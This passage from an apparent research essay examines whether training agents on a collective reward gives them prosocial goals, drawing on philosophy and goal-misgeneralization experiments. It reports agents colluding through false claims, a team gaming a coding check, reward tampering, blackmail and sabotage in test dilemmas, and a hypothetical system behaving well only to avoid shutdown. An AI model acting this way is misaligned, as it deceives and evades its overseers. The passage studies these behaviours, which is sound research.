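Colluding agents also did better by persuading others. Their most reliable tactic was to present a poor choice as in the other agent's interest. Claiming authority or offering favours sometimes backfired, because the colluders then competed for the same attractive task. In the scheduling game, as more colluders repeated a false claim about someone's availability, more agents believed it, though the claim affected the group's total less than it affected the agents' beliefs. Monitoring the secret channel and checking claims each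 reduced collusion significantly.

None of this shows what training on a collective reward does to a model, because Nakamura and colleagues used models as their developers had released them and gave them the shared objective only as an instruction. But their method could be used on models that were trained on a collective reward, including Avalon-M1's checkpoints.

### Teamwork, silence and collusion

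If agents testing a product for safety divide the tests and help one another finish, that is ordinary teamwork. If each of them refuses to sign a false report but none tells the regulator about it, they are staying silent towards outsiders. If they agree to sign the report and give the regulator the same false explanation, they are colluding.

Agents can stay silent about a problem without agreeing to do so. Each may assume that another will report it, or may see no reason to spend time on reporting. This silence can do as much harm as collusion, but the remedy is different. Rewarding reports might be enough to end it, and Zarov and colleagues plan to try this. If agents had agreed to hide the problem, an auditor would also have to look for false reports and for pressure on members who wanted to speak.

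A team can also cooperate perfectly and still defeat its designer's purpose. One task in Avalon-M1's training was to write a database server in Rust. An organisation submitted a Rust program that started a server written in Python, and this earned the shared reward until the researchers changed the checks. Colosseum's measure would show a loss only if the auditor could score the intended task separately from the reward. Single agents find such shortcuts too, so this case does not show that sharing a reward makes shortcuts more likely.

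Researchers could test directly for a narrow team goal by training one model on individual rewards and another on a collective reward, with the same tasks and time limits. They could then offer teams of each model an action that gives two teammates 2 points apiece but takes points from an outsider, and vary the outsider's loss. A team that counts everyone's points equally would stop taking the action once the loss rose above 4, while a team that counts only its own members' points would take it however large the loss. The researchers could also test what causes the silence by making reports instant and free in some runs. If the agents then reported as often as they had early in training, time pressure would be a better explanation than loyalty to the team.

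## Does the way the cooperation was trained settle what the agents want?

A collective reward strengthens behaviour that raises the group's payoff and weakens behaviour that lowers it. Several motives can produce the same helpful behaviour, and rewarding that behaviour may produce any of them, so this training history does not establish that the agents aim to raise the group's payoff. Some philosophers hold that a state's history of selection determines what the state is about, which gives some support to inferring that aim from the training.

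### What a history of selection could fix

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys theories on which the content of a mental state depends on its function, and its function depends on why past selection favoured it. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has that function. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who helped develop these theories, hold that functions can come from learning as well as evolution, so their theories could apply to trained agents.

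Papineau's version suits the inference best. He holds that the content of a desire is the effect that led selection to favour it, and when selection happens through learning, that effect is whatever brought the reward. Suppose an agent in Clean Up has an internal state that sends it to the river, and training strengthened that state because cleaning raised the group's return. The state would then be a desire for the group to do well. If the agent kept cleaning among strangers who had already cleaned enough, it would still have that desire but fail to satisfy it, just as a heart can fail to pump.

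However, cleaning raises the return through a chain of effects in which the river gets cleaner, more apples grow and teammates pick them. Training favoured the state for all of these effects, so it doesn't settle which of them the agent wants. Papineau's solution is to choose the most immediate effect that the desire itself is responsible for. On that reading, the agent may want only a clean river.

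Theories that use a state's history to explain what it represents can also give different answers for the same history. In a story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski, colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that makes them detect and enjoy red. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made climbing the hill useful. On Karen Neander's theory, it represents red, because the mechanism responds to red and has never been sensitive to snorf. Similarly, a state that responds to brown water and triggers cleaning might mean "cleaning here will help the group" on Millikan's theory but only "brown water" on Neander's. Neander's theory covers perception and does not assign goals, so it doesn't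 support inferring what the agents want from how they were trained.

Pietroski points out that the kimu would walk up to a red flag planted among the snorf. Knowing that they respond to red would help more in predicting their behaviour than knowing why evolution favoured the response. The same problem arises for trained agents. An agent with a prosocial goal, as defined at the start, changes its behaviour when the beneficial action changes. A state can have the function of helping the group without making the agent adapt in this way.

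In the Swampman thought experiment, an exact physical copy of a person comes into existence by chance. On the standard versions of these theories, the copy has no beliefs or desires because it has no history. They likewise imply that if a network's random starting weights happened to match the final weights of a network trained on a collective reward, the two would act identically in every situation, but only the trained one could have a goal. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about such cases may be wrong, as intuitions about the nature of water once were. Even if they are right, the difference between the two networks would not help anyone decide which to trust with strangers.

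### Several motives for the same help

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguish two meanings of altruism. Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that raises others' chances of surviving and reproducing while lowering the actor's own. Psychological altruism is wanting others to do well for their own sake. An insect can be an evolutionary altruist without wanting anything. A parent who feeds a crying child may want the child to thrive, or may only want the crying to stop.

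An agent that leaves the orchard to clean the river gives up apples for its teammates, so its behaviour resembles evolutionary altruism. But under a collective reward, the agent's training signal includes its teammates' apples, so cleaning is no sacrifice by that measure. Training can therefore produce an agent that cleans without producing one that puts others' interests above its own reward.

Sober and Wilson nevertheless think evolution probably did produce psychological altruists. One of their arguments is that a parent who wants only pleasure will help a child only when it believes that helping will bring pleasure, and that belief may fail. A parent who wants the child to do well does not depend on that belief, so it will help more reliably. *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* reports philosopher Stephen Stich's reply that the most plausible of their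 arguments overlooks findings from cognitive science and does not rule out selfish explanations. For instance, evolution might have given parents a very persistent belief that helping will bring pleasure.

The reliability argument may work for parents, but it applies to trained agents only if their training is varied enough that a mere habit of helping would fail.

### What reward reinforces

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. Selecting for a result does not in general produce something that pursues that result. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people mostly pursue food, friendship and other things that used to coincide with it. Reward likewise strengthens whatever computations led to it. If the goal is always the only red object, rewarding an agent for reaching the goal selects just as strongly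 for reaching red objects.

Turner's essay is mainly about whether agents come to value the reward signal itself. It defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. From a designer's point of view, an agent trained on a collective reward could therefore go wrong by pursuing either something that merely accompanied the group's benefit or the number that was supposed to measure that benefit. In most toy games the number and the benefit are the same thing, so no test inside the game could show which one an agent is pursuing.

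The argument covers policy gradient methods such as PPO. Some other algorithms store an estimated value for every situation and provably settle on the policy with the most reward, but Turner notes the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could do. The question post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

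In a later post under the name TurnTrout, Turner withdrew one supporting argument. The original essay had assumed that agents would not have learned about reward early in training, so training could not reinforce thoughts about it. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still expects that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. In an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model towards tampering with its own reward, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

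Experiments with simpler agents show how a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward in training had depended only on the coin, but an agent that simply ran right would have earned just as much.

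A second experiment is closer to the cleaning case. An agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. When later placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Cleaning is a means to getting apples, as keys were a means to opening chests, so a group trained with a river that always needed cleaning might learn to value cleaning for its own sake.

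### What richer training rules out

A defender of the inference could reply that these agents were trained in an unusually narrow range of situations. In the CoinRun experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. More varied training should leave fewer goals that fit how the agent behaved, and it would be hard to say that an agent that did well throughout very varied training was merely following a habit.

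This reply is right about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect depends on how often the rival goals lead to different actions and how much reward is then at stake. An agent that ran past a misplaced coin in 2% of levels would lose at most 0.2 points per level on average, out of 10. Now suppose an always-cooperate policy plays the harsher prisoner's dilemma and 2% of its partners always defect. With those partners, the pair earns 3 but would earn 4 if the policy defected, so the average loss is only 0.02 out of about 6. Training would push much more weakly against that policy, and designers may need to make such episodes more common.

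*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" if they separate the intended goal from a substitute. In two of its three environments, every training method did well on the other levels, so success on them was no evidence of which goal an agent had learned. The table applies this idea to collective reward.

| Rival to the goal of helping the group | Training that would count against it |
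|---|---|
| Repeat what worked with familiar partners | Partners with different habits |
| Always cooperate | Payoffs that make defecting better for the total |
| Do one helpful job, such as cleaning | Tasks where that job is useless or harmful |
| Help only those whose payoffs the reward includes | A reward that also includes outsiders |
| Raise the reward signal, whoever benefits | None, since training reinforces whatever raises the signal |
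| Help the group only during training | None, since the agent always helps in training |

Varying partners, payoffs and tasks can remove the first three rivals. Including outsiders in the reward helps with the fourth, but the designer will usually leave out someone's payoff. No amount of training on the same reward would remove the last two. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme version of the last one, in which a capable system with an undesired goal behaves well because it knows that its designers would otherwise shut it down.

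Many ordinary alternative goals are also consistent with training because some features of the world never change during it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables for a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and kept booking them during it, although the user now wanted video calls. Designers can vary the features they think of, but they can't list them all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general result that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may learn one that makes it act wrongly elsewhere. Perfect feedback doesn't prevent this. An agent that always receives correct labels for computer code may still learn to predict what the engineer would say rather than which code is correct.

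But a rival goal is not likely just because it fits the training. A goal of helping the group except on one untested map also fits, but nothing in training would lead an agent to it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that agents tend to learn substitutes that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. This is a problem for collective reward in games like Clean Up, where dirty water is visible on the screen but the benefit of cleaning arrives later and goes to teammates who may be out of sight.

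Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the learned goal from the history. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each of these 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. They then gave each object a score such that

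$$P(\text{agent prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two objects' scores. An object that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the other pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations that training had never covered.

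Those preferences depended on more than the latest reward. Agents generally followed shape more than colour, although both had identified the goal equally well. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, and reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably. If the same holds for teams, an agent trained on its individual reward before a collective one may end up with different goals from one trained in the opposite order. An agent's training history would then be good evidence about its goals, but only for someone who also knew how that kind of network learns.

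### Expecting less of others

An agent's actions also depend on its beliefs. For example, the Avalon-M1 agents chose the safe option in a stag hunt because they doubted that enough others would join them in hunting the stag.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed what language models expect of people and measured how the models' behaviour changed. They did not use a collective reward. They trained copies of one model on different sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The sets described the same 1,625 situations, but in one set most users wanted to help others and in another most wanted to exploit them. The models then played a trust game. Each started with $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received three times that amount and could send some back.

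If a model sends $x$ dollars and expects the other player to return a fraction $q$ of the tripled amount, it expects to end up with

$$10 - x + 3qx$$

A selfish player should therefore send everything if it expects more than a third back, and nothing if it expects less. A group maximiser should send everything even to someone it distrusts, because the pair's total is $10 + 2x$ whatever the other player returns. Low expectations of the other player could therefore explain why a group maximiser hunts hare in the stag hunt, but they can't explain why it would keep its money in this game.

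When they knew nothing about the other player's past, models that had read about exploitative users expected less back, and sent less to people, than models that had read about helpful users. Their distrust depended on whether a person decided how much to return. After seeing a record of ten exploitative exchanges, they sent an average of $0.08 when a person decided, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record did. The other player kept whatever was not returned in both cases, so a general reluctance to part with money cannot explain the difference.

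Other results suggest that the documents changed more than the models' expectations of repayment. When the other player was an AI user with a record of generous returns, both kinds of model expected about $15 back from $10. With that forecast, a selfish player would send everything, and so would a group maximiser. The models that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60, while the others sent only $3.70. The others may have been more cautious about risk, or their stated forecasts may not have guided their choices. In another version, the other player could not return any money, so expected repayment could not affect giving. The models that had read about helpful users still gave AI users more on average than the other models did, although the other models' giving varied widely between training runs.

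Evidence from a shared fishery was similarly mixed. Kumar and colleagues put one model that had read about exploitative users among four that had not, and told each to maximise its own long-term income. The model that had read about them took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, compared with a sustainable share of 10, and none of the 15 groups kept the fishery going for a year. Expecting others to overfish might explain the large first catch, but that expectation alone makes it harder to explain why the model also planned in private to mislead the others in every run.

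The study shows that reading about people can change how a model cooperates even when the reward stays the same, so a change in behaviour after collective-reward training need not mean that the agent's goals changed. For Avalon-M1, a tester could remove an agent's uncertainty about the others by telling it that exactly five of them had already committed to stag, one short of the number needed. An agent that had held back only because it doubted the others would commit should then join them.

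### Policies that may have no goals

Some agents may be too simple for the question to have an answer. A policy that always pulls the third lever has a disposition to pull it, and saying that it wants to pull the lever adds nothing. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a goal purely in terms of behaviour. Under their definition, asking what a prosocially trained agent wants just means asking what it would do across a range of situations.

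Even theories based on selection history can require more than that history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea's theory requires a system to produce an outcome in response to varied inputs and under varied conditions, using internal parts that correspond to features of its surroundings. The agent that pulls one lever would fail this test no matter how long it had trained, while an agent that tracked which jobs its teammates had left undone might pass.

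*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures the difference from behaviour. It tests whether an agent's path through a small grid is better explained by some goal or by some arbitrary rule of movement. An agent that went to where the goal used to be had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had a probability of about 7%. The method can therefore recognise an agent with the wrong goal, but the calculation is impractical in large environments and does not extend naturally to several agents acting together.

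Evidence from inside an agent could help where its behaviour is ambiguous. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates rose near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached it, but the actor ran straight through in all 114 cases. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to assign high value to the wall, so neither had learned the rewarded goal.

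Researchers could examine a prosocially trained agent in the same way, checking whether its critic's estimates rise when a teammate is about to benefit. But the CoinRun result suggests that even if they do, the actor may be pursuing something else. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they found a signal for teammates' payoffs inside the actor, altered it, and saw the agent's choices change as predicted. A language model's written reasoning is easier to read but harder to interpret, because, as TurnTrout points out, a model that writes about getting more reward may value reward, see it as a means to something else, or just be using the word loosely for doing well.

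### Training the reasons for an action

Two training histories can teach the same action and still generalise differently. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave copies of one Claude model different extra training, then measured how often each copy acted badly in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its assigned goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

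| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals with fuller ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The model made the right choice in all the refusal examples, but those examples worked much better when it also explained its values. The advice examples were the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. They matched the best result with a small fraction of the text, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated check for misconduct. Being unlike the test was not enough by itself, since the rate of bad actions was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude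 rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

In another experiment, they trained models on documents about that statement and on stories of AI systems behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, much as Brown and Young's agents kept some of their early preferences. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so they may have learned to describe a character without fully adopting it.

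None of these models were trained on a collective reward, and a low rate of misconduct is evidence of how they behave, which doesn't settle what they want. The results do suggest a weakness in using collective reward to teach concern for others. The reward rises when the group does well, without indicating who benefited or why that mattered. Researchers could test whether this information helps by training two sets of teams on the same shared reward, after first teaching one set to explain who gains and who loses from each action. If the explanations changed the goal, those teams should be more willing to give up reward to spare an outsider whose losses the reward had never counted.
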